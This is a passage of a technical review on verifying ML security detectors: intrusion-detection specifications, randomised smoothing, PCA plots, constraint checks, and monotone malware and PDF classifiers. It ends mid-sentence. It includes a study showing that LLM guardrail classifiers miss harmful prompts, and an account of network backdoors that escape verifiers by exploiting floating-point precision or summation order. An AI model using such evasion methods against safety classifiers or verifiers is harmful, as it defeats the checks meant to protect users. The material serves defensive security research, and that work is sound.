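Flood and colleagues rarely wrote a useful specification that the verifier could prove on the first try. When the verifier returned a counterexample, a person examined it. If it had impossible packet sizes, gaps or flags, the researchers rewrote the specification to exclude it and ran the verifier again. Some specifications went through more than 40 counterexamples, each taking about 30 seconds to compute.

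This procedure excludes impossible vectors one kind at a time, and it depends on the expert recognising them. Suppose the verifier returns a flow with a 45-second gap, and the expert has never seen a web connection pause for that long. If the expert calls the flow impossible and limits gaps to 20 seconds, the proof may succeed, but the specification no longer covers a real attack, because an attacker can wait 45 seconds. Neither the verifier nor the final proof reveals this, so a defender would want a record of each excluded counterexample and the reason for excluding it.

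There are also reasons to keep the regions small, since a narrower rule is easier to prove and a wider one may include benign traffic or contradict another rule. Flood and colleagues leave part of the decision boundary unspecified for this reason, and they do not claim that a complete description of malicious traffic is possible. They also counted how many recorded flows their specifications cover, but this tests containment only for known traffic.

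### What the improved F1 scores measure

Flood and colleagues trained detectors for denial-of-service attacks on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on two other collections. One was its successor from 2018. The other, which they call DetGen after the tool that produced it, contains attack traffic they generated at several bandwidths and with different page sizes or padding. For comparison they included LUCID, a more complex detector that Marabou cannot verify. The table shows F1 scores:

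| Detector | 2018 collection | DetGen |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.5421 | 0.5468 |
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.5583 | 0.5622 |
| Small network, trained on global specifications | 0.9111 | 0.9521 |

They also trained a network to be locally robust with PGD at ε = 0.1 and verified that it was robust around each input point. Its F1 score on traffic from another dataset was only 0.5792, about the same as after ordinary training. The test sets contained equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, so labeling every flow malicious would have scored 0.67 by the usual definition of F1. The network was therefore practically useless on that dataset, even though its proof of local robustness was valid.

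This is probably because a ball around a recorded flow contains only small changes to each number, while a different bandwidth or page size changes many numbers at once, and by more. The global specifications include what an expert knows such floods have in common, especially that connections follow each other quickly.

The high scores in the last row come from training on examples generated from the specifications. The proof does not change the network. The experiment shows that expert rules can produce useful training data and, separately, that the resulting network satisfies the rules. It cannot show whether passing the verifier predicts better detection, because it does not include a network that was trained on the same data but failed verification.

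The experiment also measures generalisation rather than resistance to deliberate evasion. The test attacks varied in speed and size, but nobody chose these variations by studying the trained network. An attacker who knew that the network relied on TimeElapsed could leave more time between connections, though this would weaken a flood from one machine. The attacker could also spread the connections over many machines, so that each pair of addresses connected rarely, without necessarily weakening the flood.

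The results on unfamiliar attacks call for similar caution. With the specification-based examples, a network trained only on floods raised its F1 score from 0.4456 to 0.8871 on password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol, in the 2018 collection. On password guessing over FTP, a file-transfer protocol, the score rose from 0.4914 to 0.8938. Flood and colleagues explain that password guessing also involves rapid connections. The network had learned a cue that several attacks share, so an attacker who can avoid it might evade detection in all of them.

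In their one test with altered inputs, Flood and colleagues applied two gradient-based feature-space attacks to networks with an accuracy of at least 0.85 on the test floods, using perturbations up to about ε = 0.1. Networks that had learned the specifications well kept nearly perfect accuracy against the simpler, one-step attack and did somewhat worse against the iterative one. Accuracy sometimes rose as the perturbation grew, which they attribute to clipping values to the permitted range. The attacks did not have to produce realisable traffic. In the thesis, Flood states that satisfying the global limits does not imply adversarial robustness in general.

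### The cost of a proof

Flood reports that accuracy on the training collection fell from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96 after specification-based training. Flood argues that overfitting probably inflated the original figure, since the same classifier did so badly on other data. This is plausible, but a defender whose network traffic resembles the training data would still notice the loss. Flood also mentions a considerable training overhead but doesn't quantify it.

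Verification itself was manageable for the small network, which has about 44,000 parameters. All the global specifications together took roughly eight minutes. Flood and colleagues then verified the specification for infrequent web traffic on larger networks with up to four hidden layers:

| Parameters | Verification time |
|---|---|
| 43,776 | 41 seconds |
| 449,154 | 4 minutes |
| 963,330 | 17 minutes |
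| 2,842,882 | 5.5 hours |

The largest network has 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 480 times as long to verify. All eight networks tested satisfied the specification with its limits unchanged, so a designer can do the slow manual refinement on a small network and verify a large one only once. However, the result covers only one specification, which requires the label "benign".

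### Proving the wrong thing

A specification that requires the label "benign" can instead help an attacker, because the proof guarantees that the detector will miss any malicious flow inside the specification's region. The specification for infrequent web traffic covers any flow with a normal opening, request, packet sizes and gaps, provided enough time has passed since the last connection between the same addresses. A flood from many machines could consist entirely of such flows. The specification is still reasonable for a detector that judges one flow at a time, because each of these connections may look exactly like an ordinary visit. But the defender needs another way to detect the flood.

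A simple mistake in a specification could reverse the guarantee. Flood and colleagues describe their specification for rapid web traffic as a rule for detecting high-volume attacks, and name it HulkAttacks after a tool that floods web servers. But the printed formula, which the thesis repeats, ends in "benign", so it would require a network to classify that traffic as benign. This is apparently a misprint, because the surrounding text describes rapid connections as a sign of malicious traffic and the trained networks detect floods well.

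If the formula in the code had the same error, a network that satisfied it would label every flood in the region benign. The verifier would still report success, because it checks the network against the formula, not against what the researchers meant. Testing the network on recorded floods would expose this mistake immediately, but an error that affects only rare traffic, or traffic missing from the test data, could easily remain.

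The printed rule for malformed connections may be an example. It requires the label "malicious" for any flow without a normal TCP opening, and it defines normal as including a first packet of exactly 52 bytes. Read literally, the rule covers every UDP flow, including ordinary address lookups, and every web connection whose first packet is another size. That may do no harm if the detector only receives one kind of web traffic, but on a mixed network, a detector proven to meet this specification would be certain to raise false alarms.

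### Guarantees from random noise

Complete verification is too slow for many networks, but randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the detector on each and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed model, not to the original detector.

In the standard version, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the label "malicious", and p is above one half, the certified radius is

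r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the original input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this reduces the malicious share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The majority cannot change until this share reaches one half, which happens when d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

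With σ = 0.05 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and the radius is about 0.1. In the delay example, the smoothed detector would keep its label if the delay changed by up to 10 seconds. In practice, one estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The distance d is the straight-line distance across all features, so changing several features at once leaves less room to change each one.

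BARS adapts smoothing to traffic detectors by learning what noise to add. Flood and colleagues applied it to a denial-of-service detector that satisfied their global specifications. BARS returned radii much greater than 1, although every feature lies between 0 and 1. A radius larger than a feature's entire range doesn't show whether a flow is near the decision boundary or far from it. The share of flows certified as robust was the same at every ε.

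Flood and colleagues found that the noise overwhelmingly pushed features below zero. Clipping the values back to the range from 0 to 1 then left the detector's output unchanged. In the formula, noise that hardly ever changes the label makes p close to 1 and the radius very large. The radius is large here because the noise did not cover realistic values, so it does not show that the detector tolerates realistic changes.

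The comparison involved a single setting, with a detector trained in an unusual way. Flood and colleagues say that BARS works as intended in more general settings and that they did not mean to replace it, since the two methods have different goals. In the abstract of the thesis, Flood claims more broadly that the verification approach "outperforms model certification techniques" and that such techniques fail in likely settings. One failed application is not enough to support this.

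Traffic features also mix different kinds of values. Gaussian noise suits a delay but not a protocol code. Noise for codes has to switch between valid ones at random, and the guarantee then holds for up to a certain number of changed codes. Even with suitable noise for each feature, the method treats features as separate unless its design includes their dependencies. The guarantee still covers an attack only if its feature changes stay within the certified radius, and an attacker who inserts a packet may change more features than the radius allows.

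### Counterexamples that nobody can turn into an attack

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, faced the same problem with guardrail classifiers, which screen text going into or out of a language model for harmful content. Small changes to the numbers that represent a text have no clear meaning, so a ball around a prompt is a poor specification. They instead ran 10,000 prompts labelled harmful through each classifier, recorded the vector each prompt produced in the last hidden layer, and drew a box around these vectors, rotated to fit them closely. Their specification required every point in the box to score as harmful.

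Only the final step of the classifier lies between this vector and the score. It computes a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The lowest possible sum in the box is therefore easy to compute:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits in direction i. In each direction, we take the limit that gives the lower product, then add up these products. The chosen limits define a corner of the box, and if the score there is above the classifier's threshold, the whole box passes. For classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the boxes always failed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box or several smaller ones.

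An obvious objection is that the worst corner may combine values that no text produces together, just as a perturbation ball contains flows whose total contradicts their mean. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot convert the corner back into a prompt. Their answer is that some of the original harmful prompts already scored below the threshold:

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
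| Lowest score of a harmful prompt | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Threshold with best balance | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Stricter threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

This partly answers the objection. The classifiers miss real prompts, so impossible vectors alone do not explain the failed proofs. But for the single box, the proof attempt was unnecessary because running the classifier on the prompts had already revealed the weakness. That box was built to contain all 10,000 prompts, so the proof must fail if any of them scores below the threshold. For the smaller boxes, Kezins and colleagues do not show which ones contain low-scoring prompts, so impossible corners could still explain some of those failures.

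The Llama classifier shows the value of this plain test. It caught all 100 harmful prompts in the evaluation set but, at the same threshold, missed at least one in the larger set of 10,000. Verification could have added something if the classifier had scored every prompt in a box correctly and the verifier had then found a failure at a point between them, but the objection would be hardest to answer in that case.

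Even a successful proof would have had limits. Kezins and colleagues built the box for Llama from 9,900 harmful prompts, but it contained only 23% of the 100 they had held back. Several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%, so a proof over them would have covered about a quarter of new harmful prompts, even from the same dataset. For GPT-2, the single box contained 83% of the held-back prompts, but many harmless prompts also fell inside, so the specification required the classifier to flag those too.

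Kezins and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of each distribution scored above the threshold. At the best-balanced threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. No single extreme corner decides these figures, but they depend on how well the fitted distributions match real prompts. Attackers also choose prompts deliberately, so they may concentrate on those that score below the threshold.

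### When the deployed model is not the one in the proof

Even a correct proof over the right region applies to a mathematical model that uses exact arithmetic. Computers round, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the answer is 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware, the software or the number of inputs processed together.

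Szász and colleagues used this to hide backdoors from verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, sensitive to the order of addition, classified 0.11% correctly on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

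They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. All of them detected the easiest of three backdoors based on the order of addition but missed the hardest one and the backdoor based on precision. Szász and colleagues could not trigger the hardest backdoor in any of the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it, since another environment might trigger it. They did not test Marabou.

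These backdoors require someone to tamper with the network before deployment, which an attacker who can only send traffic cannot do. The results therefore do not show that rounding routinely invalidates proofs about networks that have not been tampered with. For those networks, the main risk is that rounding moves a score close to the threshold to the wrong side of it. The risk is greater for a defender who buys or downloads a network together with its proof, because the supplier may have designed the network to behave differently on the defender's hardware.

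Although Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, they show that interval bounds remain valid for a deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. A defender would have to repeat the verification after any hardware or software change that alters these details.

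## What do principal-component plots show about the overlap?

A specification defines a region of feature space, and a defender will want to know how that region compares with recorded traffic. The flood detector built by Flood and colleagues takes 42 numbers per flow, four for each of the first ten packets and two for the whole flow, so the region can't be plotted directly. They instead used principal component analysis (PCA) to compute two axes for a scatter plot. The plot shows only limited overlap between the recorded training flows and the vectors they generated from their specifications. The conclusions one can draw from this depend on what PCA keeps and discards.

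### From many features to two axes

PCA replaces the original features with new ones, called principal components, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data* traces the method back about a century, to Pearson and Hotelling.

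Take four invented flows with three features: the kilobytes sent (x₁), the kilobytes received (x₂) and the total (x₃). PCA then works as follows:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average flow μ, here (0.2, 0.2, 0.4). Flow A in the table below, for example, becomes (−0.1, −0.1, −0.2).
2. Compute the covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
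3. Find the directions c, each of length one, for which S c = λ c. The number λ is the variance of the data along c. Sort the directions from the largest λ to the smallest.
4. Project each flow onto the first two directions, z₁ = c₁ · (x − μ) and z₂ = c₂ · (x − μ), and plot z₁ against z₂.

| Flow | Sent | Received | Total | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.245 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.141 |
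| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.141 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0 |

The first direction is (1, 1, 2)/√6, which measures how large a flow is. The second is (1, −1, 0)/√2, which measures whether the client sent more than it received. The variances along the three directions are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.

The explained variance is the share of the total variance that the plotted components keep, (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃). Here it is 100%, and the first component alone would keep 75%. According to *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on genetic data, it is not unusual for two components to capture over 95%. A high figure means the plot accurately shows the data used to compute the axes, but other points, such as the output of an attack, may differ from those data in a direction the plot leaves out.

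### What the plot of flood traffic compares

Flood and colleagues plotted recorded flows from their training data alongside vectors that PGD had found inside the regions of their specifications. They projected only the bounded features, such as web request size, and left out related features such as TimeElapsed, so the plot should not reflect the cue their flood rules mainly depend on.

They attribute the limited overlap to their own restrictions, such as keeping only four patterns of packet directions to make verification practical. In the thesis, Flood says the plot represents "the restricted verifiable subspace".

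About 40% of the malicious flows follow other patterns, so some recorded flows would have no generated vectors near them. Any generated vectors that lie away from the recorded flows may be useful additions to a narrow dataset. Flood reports that the generated values of TimeElapsed are densest where the training values are sparse, and presents this as an advantage. But PGD may also have found combinations of values that no traffic has, and the plot would not distinguish these from useful additions.

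The generated points don't outline the whole region, because PGD searches for vectors that the model handles badly and may leave other parts empty. Flood and colleagues do not report the explained variance or whether they computed the axes from the recorded flows, the generated vectors or both. The plot includes no traffic from a live attacker trying to evade the detector, so it cannot show whether the generated vectors resemble such traffic.

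### An impossible flow that looks ordinary

In the four invented flows, the total equals the amount sent plus the amount received, so x₃ = x₁ + x₂. Suppose a feature-space attack shifts every flow by (0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Flow A becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), a connection in which the client sent 200 bytes and received 200, but the total is 100 bytes.

No connection can have these values, but the shifted flow A has the same coordinates in the plot as the original, z₁ = −0.245 and z₂ = 0. The shift is at right angles to both axes, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0 and 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0. The other three flows also keep their coordinates, so the impossible flows overlap perfectly with the real ones.

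The plot hides the shift because PCA ranks directions by variance. The shift lies entirely along the third direction, (1, 1, −1)/√3. The real flows don't vary in this direction, because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is always zero, so PCA ranks it last and the plot omits it. The more closely real traffic satisfies a linear equation, the more reliably a PCA plot fitted to that traffic hides violations of the equation.

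Fitting the axes to the real and shifted flows together may not reveal the difference between them. The third direction then has a variance of 0.0075, below the second direction's 0.01, so the plot still omits it. The attack would have to shift each feature by more than about 0.115 for the difference to become visible.

### A feasible flow that looks foreign

Suppose we add a fourth feature, the longest gap between packets. In a larger set of recorded flows, it is spread evenly between 1 and 3 seconds and is unrelated to the other features. An attacker waits 30 seconds before sending the next packet. Waiting takes no skill, and the attack still works if the server keeps the connection open.

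When gaps are measured in seconds, their variance is about 0.33, much larger than the variance of the byte counts, so the first component is the gap. The recorded flows lie between −1 and 1 on that axis, and the delayed flow lies at 28. A reader of the plot might dismiss the delayed flow as unrealistic, although it is easy to send.

If the researcher records the gap in minutes instead, its variance falls to about 0.0001 and it drops out of the first two components. The delayed flow then appears in the middle of the recorded flows. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix, removes this dependence on units. But it gives every feature the same variance, whether or not that feature matters to the attack.

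Projecting points onto the axes can bring them closer together but never move them further apart. Groups that are far apart in the plot are therefore also far apart in the features used to make it, but groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in another direction. So the separation in Flood and colleagues' plot is probably real for the bounded features. But a vector far from recorded traffic may still be realisable, since an attacker trying to evade a detector has good reason to do something the training data do not contain.

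### When PCA served as a detector

Image researchers once hoped to use principal components to detect adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten proposed detection methods, three of which used PCA. One of the three, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on the observation that later components carry more weight in adversarial images than in natural ones.

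Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Natural and adversarial images did not differ on the first components but differed greatly on the last ones. They traced the difference to the image borders, where pixels in natural images are almost always black and the attack had made some slightly brighter. The last 74 components, which mainly represent these border pixels, contributed less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.

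On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. On MNIST, they restricted their attack to the first principal components, and the detector missed the altered images.

In the invented flows, as in the MNIST images, the difference lies where the original data hardly vary. This suggests that a researcher checking generated flows should look at the last components as well as the first. In the example, every real flow scores 0 on the third component and every shifted flow scores 0.173. This check works directly when features are related by a sum, and the identity "mean = total/count" becomes a sum after taking logarithms.

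However, a direction can lack variance either because a rule prevents variation or because the data happens to contain none. For example, the total must equal the sum of its parts, but someone could write a digit that reaches the edge of the image even if none in the dataset does. Similarly, a traffic flag that never appears in the recordings produces a component with no variance, even if any attacker could set it. PCA doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone who understands the protocol has to decide which regularities are real constraints.

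The other two methods worked no better. One trained the classifier on only the first components so that an attacker could not exploit the later ones. The best version kept 25 components, and attacks on it needed nearly three times as large a change, on average, as attacks on the same type of network with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder still to attack, and restricting such a network to the first components did not help. The third method applied PCA to values inside the network. On MNIST, its first stage caught 62% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images but also flagged 37% of natural ones.

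### How much recorded traffic the specifications cover

Flood and colleagues also counted how many recorded flows fall inside their specifications. Such a count checks a flow against the bounds themselves, so it loses nothing by projection. In the table below, the malicious rows give the share of malicious flows that fall inside a malicious specification, and the benign rows give the equivalent share for benign flows:

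| Specifications | Training flows | Test flows |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, all malicious | 99.92% | 100% |
| Denial of service, verified malicious | 65.61% | 82.83% |
| Denial of service, benign | 7.11% | 2.22% |
| SSH password guessing, all malicious | 100% | 100% |
| SSH password guessing, verified malicious | 40.94% | 57.44% |
| SSH password guessing, benign | 10.88% | 0.12% |

Flood and colleagues conclude that their specifications reflect the traffic in their datasets. The figures near 100% support this for malicious traffic, but they include specifications that were not verified. Only the verified rows show how many recorded attacks a proof applies to. In the test data, 38,074 of 221,801 denial-of-service flows lie outside every verified malicious region.

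They call the low benign coverage encouraging because the benign specifications target only certain kinds of benign traffic. That is a fair reason not to expect 100% coverage, but the specifications for SSH contain only 123 of 102,624 benign test flows. Proving that the detector labels those regions correctly would therefore rule out very few false alarms.

Coverage also does not measure how well a specification separates malicious flows from benign ones. A rule that labeled every possible flow malicious would cover 100% of attacks. Readers would need the share of benign flows inside the malicious regions to rule out this problem, and the table does not include it. The omission matters here because the printed rule for malformed connections is so broad.

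The percentages count flows rather than different ways of attacking, so a tool that opens the same connection 10,000 times adds 10,000 flows. Flood lists highly repetitive data among the design flaws of such datasets. After leaving out addresses, ports and timestamps, Zaro removed 384,746 exact duplicates from the about 2.1 million flows in the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. High coverage may therefore mean that a specification describes a few tools very well.

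Coverage is measured on recorded flows, so it also doesn't give the probability that a guarantee will apply to the next attack. If an attacker pads a packet in every SSH login attempt, the printed rule covers none of those attempts because it specifies exact packet sizes, but the coverage of recorded flows is still 57.44%.

### Checks that use all the features

Researchers can compare generated and recorded flows without reducing them to two dimensions. The methods below would give different results for the two invented cases:

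| Check | Impossible total | Feasible 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Known constraints | Violated | Satisfied |
| Distance to nearest recorded flow | Short | Long |
| Classifier trained to tell generated from recorded flows | Can separate them | Can separate them |

Only the constraint check distinguishes the impossible flow from the possible one, and only if the list of constraints includes x₃ = x₁ + x₂.

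*A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) defines three measures with similar names. The constraint violation rate is the share of samples that break at least one constraint. Constraint violation coverage is the share of constraints that at least one sample breaks. The sample-wise version is the average, over all constraints, of the share of samples that break each one. If there are two constraints and four flows, and one flow breaks only the first constraint, one breaks only the second, one breaks both and one breaks neither, the three measures are 75%, 100% and 50%.

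Zaro's figure of 74% to 93% is an average over identities, so the share of altered flows with at least one violation may be higher. It isn't directly comparable with the up to 80.3% invalid examples that Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an older collection of traffic records, and filtered the results. Their published filter checks that yes/no features are 0 or 1 and that each flow has only one protocol, with a service and flags that suit it. It has no equation linking sizes, counts or durations, so some of the flows it accepts may still be impossible.

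Grini and colleagues found that filtering reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to nearly 100%, and concluded that unfiltered tests can greatly overstate the danger. Zaro found that enforcing the identities did not systematically weaken the attacks. These findings seem to conflict, but Zaro repaired inconsistent flows, whereas Grini and colleagues discarded them. If a discarded flow counts as a failed attack, severity falls even when a small correction would have produced a valid flow that evades the detector. An attacker would make that correction, so repairing flows gives a better estimate of the danger, provided that the repair leads to traffic the attacker can send.

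Constraint violations are also common in data that a model generates to resemble real records. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generative models on tables with up to 31 known constraints. On one dataset, more than 95% of the samples from all five models broke a constraint. The rate depends heavily on the data and the list of constraints. In *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), TableGAN broke at least one constraint in 8.5% of its samples on one dataset and in 100% on another.

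A flow's distance from the nearest recorded flow measures how unusual it is, which is a poor guide to whether it is valid. The impossible version of flow A is 0.173 from the real flow A, while the four real flows are each 0.283 from their nearest neighbours, so the impossible flow looks less unusual than the real ones. In a denser dataset, a distance of 0.173 would be unusual, but the 30-second delay would be much more so.

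Carlini and Wagner found a similar problem with a detector that uses the network's last hidden layer to measure how close an image is to the training images of its assigned class. They describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. So measuring distance inside a model, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did for text, does not solve the problem either.

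A classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The researcher labels one set 0 and the other 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical and the sets are the same size, the accuracy should be close to 50%. For a large number n of test examples, the accuracy is then approximately normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

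With 400 test flows, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be four standard deviations above chance. For the impossible flows, a classifier given all three features can reach 100% by checking whether x₁ + x₂ − x₃ exceeds 0.15, while one given only the two plotted coordinates can do no better than chance.

An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have missed a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that simple classifiers miss complex patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves less for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that the method is poorly suited to small datasets because it cannot use the full sample to compute the test statistic.

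The result can also depend on the choice of test. Carlini and Wagner found no significant difference between sets of 100 natural and 100 adversarial MNIST images when they used maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical test. Yet neural networks trained to recognise the same kind of attack on MNIST detected about 98% of the adversarial images when the attacker did not also try to evade them.

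Two recordings of real traffic from different networks may also be easy to tell apart, so a high accuracy needs a baseline, which a researcher could get by running the same test on two such recordings. Checking which features the classifier uses is even more informative. If it relies on x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the generator is producing impossible flows, but if it relies on the longest gap, the researcher still has to find out whether the server would wait 30 seconds.

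## Can guarantees be stated over an attacker's actual changes?

A ball around an object's feature vector leaves out much of what an attacker can do, so some researchers start from the attacker's operations instead, such as adding code to an app, deleting part of a PDF or editing bytes in a program. They work out how each operation can change the features, then prove that no permitted change switches the label from malicious to benign. The guarantee holds for every attack that uses only those operations, but it doesn't cover attacks that use others.

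### Adding without removing

The simplest guarantee of this kind concerns attackers who only add things. Take two invented Android detectors, each of which labels an app malicious if its score is above 2:

| Feature of the app | Weight in an ordinary detector | Weight in a monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requests permission to send text messages | 2 | 2 |
| Calls the function that sends them | 3 | 3 |
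| Contains a map | −2 | 0 |
| Contains a game scoreboard | −2 | 0 |

A malicious app with only the first two features scores 5 on both detectors. If its author adds a map and a scoreboard that nobody will use, the ordinary detector's score drops to 1 and the app passes as benign, while the other detector still gives it a 5.

A detector is monotone if its score never falls when a feature value rises. The proof takes two steps. First, adding code never turns a 1 into a 0, so the new vector x′ satisfies x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature. Second, no weight is negative, so

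s(x′) − s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0

The proof needs no ε, because the amount the attacker adds makes no difference.

Suppose the app's author replaces the direct call with code that decrypts the function's name while the app is running and looks the function up. The app still sends its messages, but the feature extractor no longer finds the call. The second feature falls from 1 to 0, and the score drops to 2, which the classifier labels benign. The algebra is still correct, but its premise that no feature falls is false for this change.

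The premise can fail even when the attacker removes nothing. Gimenez and colleagues note that histograms, for example, are usually not monotone features. In traffic, adding a small packet can lower the mean packet size, so a detector that is monotone in the mean can still miss an attack after the attacker adds one. Packet counts and byte totals don't have this problem because added packets can only increase them.

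Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. For example, the robust classifier's verdict can serve as the only feature, because by assumption no permitted change turns it from malicious to benign. A designer who considers only monotone detectors therefore loses nothing in principle, but still has to work out which features to use.

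### What a monotone detector gives up

Monotone detectors can also raise false alarms, as the invented example shows. A legitimate messaging app with all four features scores 1 in the ordinary detector, which is correct, and 5 in the monotone one, which is a false alarm. The app has every feature the malware has, so a monotone detector must score it at least as high.

Incer and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on Windows programs in 2018. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report in *More Is Never Less* that the monotonicity constraint lowered the trees' detection rate by about 13%. They tried to reduce this loss with MalSets, a new Android detector that uses the same kinds of text strings as DREBIN.

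In DREBIN's weighted sum, benign strings can cancel malicious ones. Detectors of this type also ignore any string that was not on their list at training time. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year.

MalSets passes each of the app's strings through a general text encoder and a small neural network, which turn it into 200 non-negative numbers. For each position, it keeps the largest value across all the strings. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights.

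With two positions instead of 200, an app whose strings have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) gets the maxima (0.9, 0.4). Adding a benign string with the values (0.3, 0.6) changes them to (0.9, 0.6). A maximum can't fall when the list grows, so the score can't fall either. Only the last step needs the constraint, and the network that evaluates single strings can be as complicated as the designer likes, because adding a string doesn't change the values of the existing ones.

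Herzog and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, out of a collection of 224,965 from Google Play. Each month, the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks grafted up to 100 pieces of benign code onto each malicious app, using recorded effects of each piece on the features. The evasion column below comes from a test in which altered apps never entered the training data. For the column before it, the attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onwards and the detectors could learn from the altered apps:

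| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, all malware altered | Detected malware that then evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone last step | 0.481 | 0.367 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0% |

Without an attack, the constraint lowers MalSets' F1 by almost 0.10. When every malicious app is altered, the constraint raises F1 by 0.017, or by 0.081 if the attacker keeps adding code to each app until its classification is no longer uncertain enough for it to be picked for labelling. A defender who expects only a few attackers to alter their apps this way might do better with the unconstrained version.

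The evasion rate of zero also covers only malware that MalSets detected before the attacker modified it. Monotonicity does not help MalSets detect malware it already misses, and an F1 of 0.384 implies many misses, many false alarms or both.

Using all strings instead of a fixed list of 10,000 raised the monotone version's F1 from 0.350 to 0.384, apparently because it reduced the messaging-app problem. For about 32% of malicious apps, at least one benign app contained all the same strings from the fixed list and more. With all strings, the share fell to 3%.

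Herzog and colleagues call removing and disguising features feasible but exclude both from their threat model. They write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features. This doesn't follow, because a monotone score may fall when any feature is removed. The maxima limit this effect, since at most 200 strings determine them and removing any other string has no effect.

### Inserting and deleting branches of a PDF

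Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, include deletion in the guarantee. Their detector is a neural network that uses Hidost's yes/no path features, of which there are 3,514 in their dataset. A PDF's object tree has up to 42 branches directly under its root, such as /Pages and /Metadata, and Chen and colleagues measure the distance between two files by the number of these branches that differ.

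This distance reflects the attacker's operations much better than a count of changed features. Inserting a thousand harmless pages can change up to 1,195 features, but it counts as a distance of one because it affects only the /Pages branch. A change to /Metadata also has a distance of one, and it affects at most four features.

To cover all insertions into /Pages, the verifier lets every absent path in that branch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the other features fixed. It computes bounds on the network's outputs using a refined form of interval bound propagation that tracks which neurons depend on the same inputs. If the malicious output stays above the benign one throughout, a single check covers up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of inserted paths. Covering all insertions at distance one takes one check per branch, which came to 143,472 checks for 3,416 malicious test files. For deletions,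 the verifier lets the present paths vary instead.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on the worst case within these intervals as well as on the original files. The table gives the share of malicious test files for which the guarantee holds:

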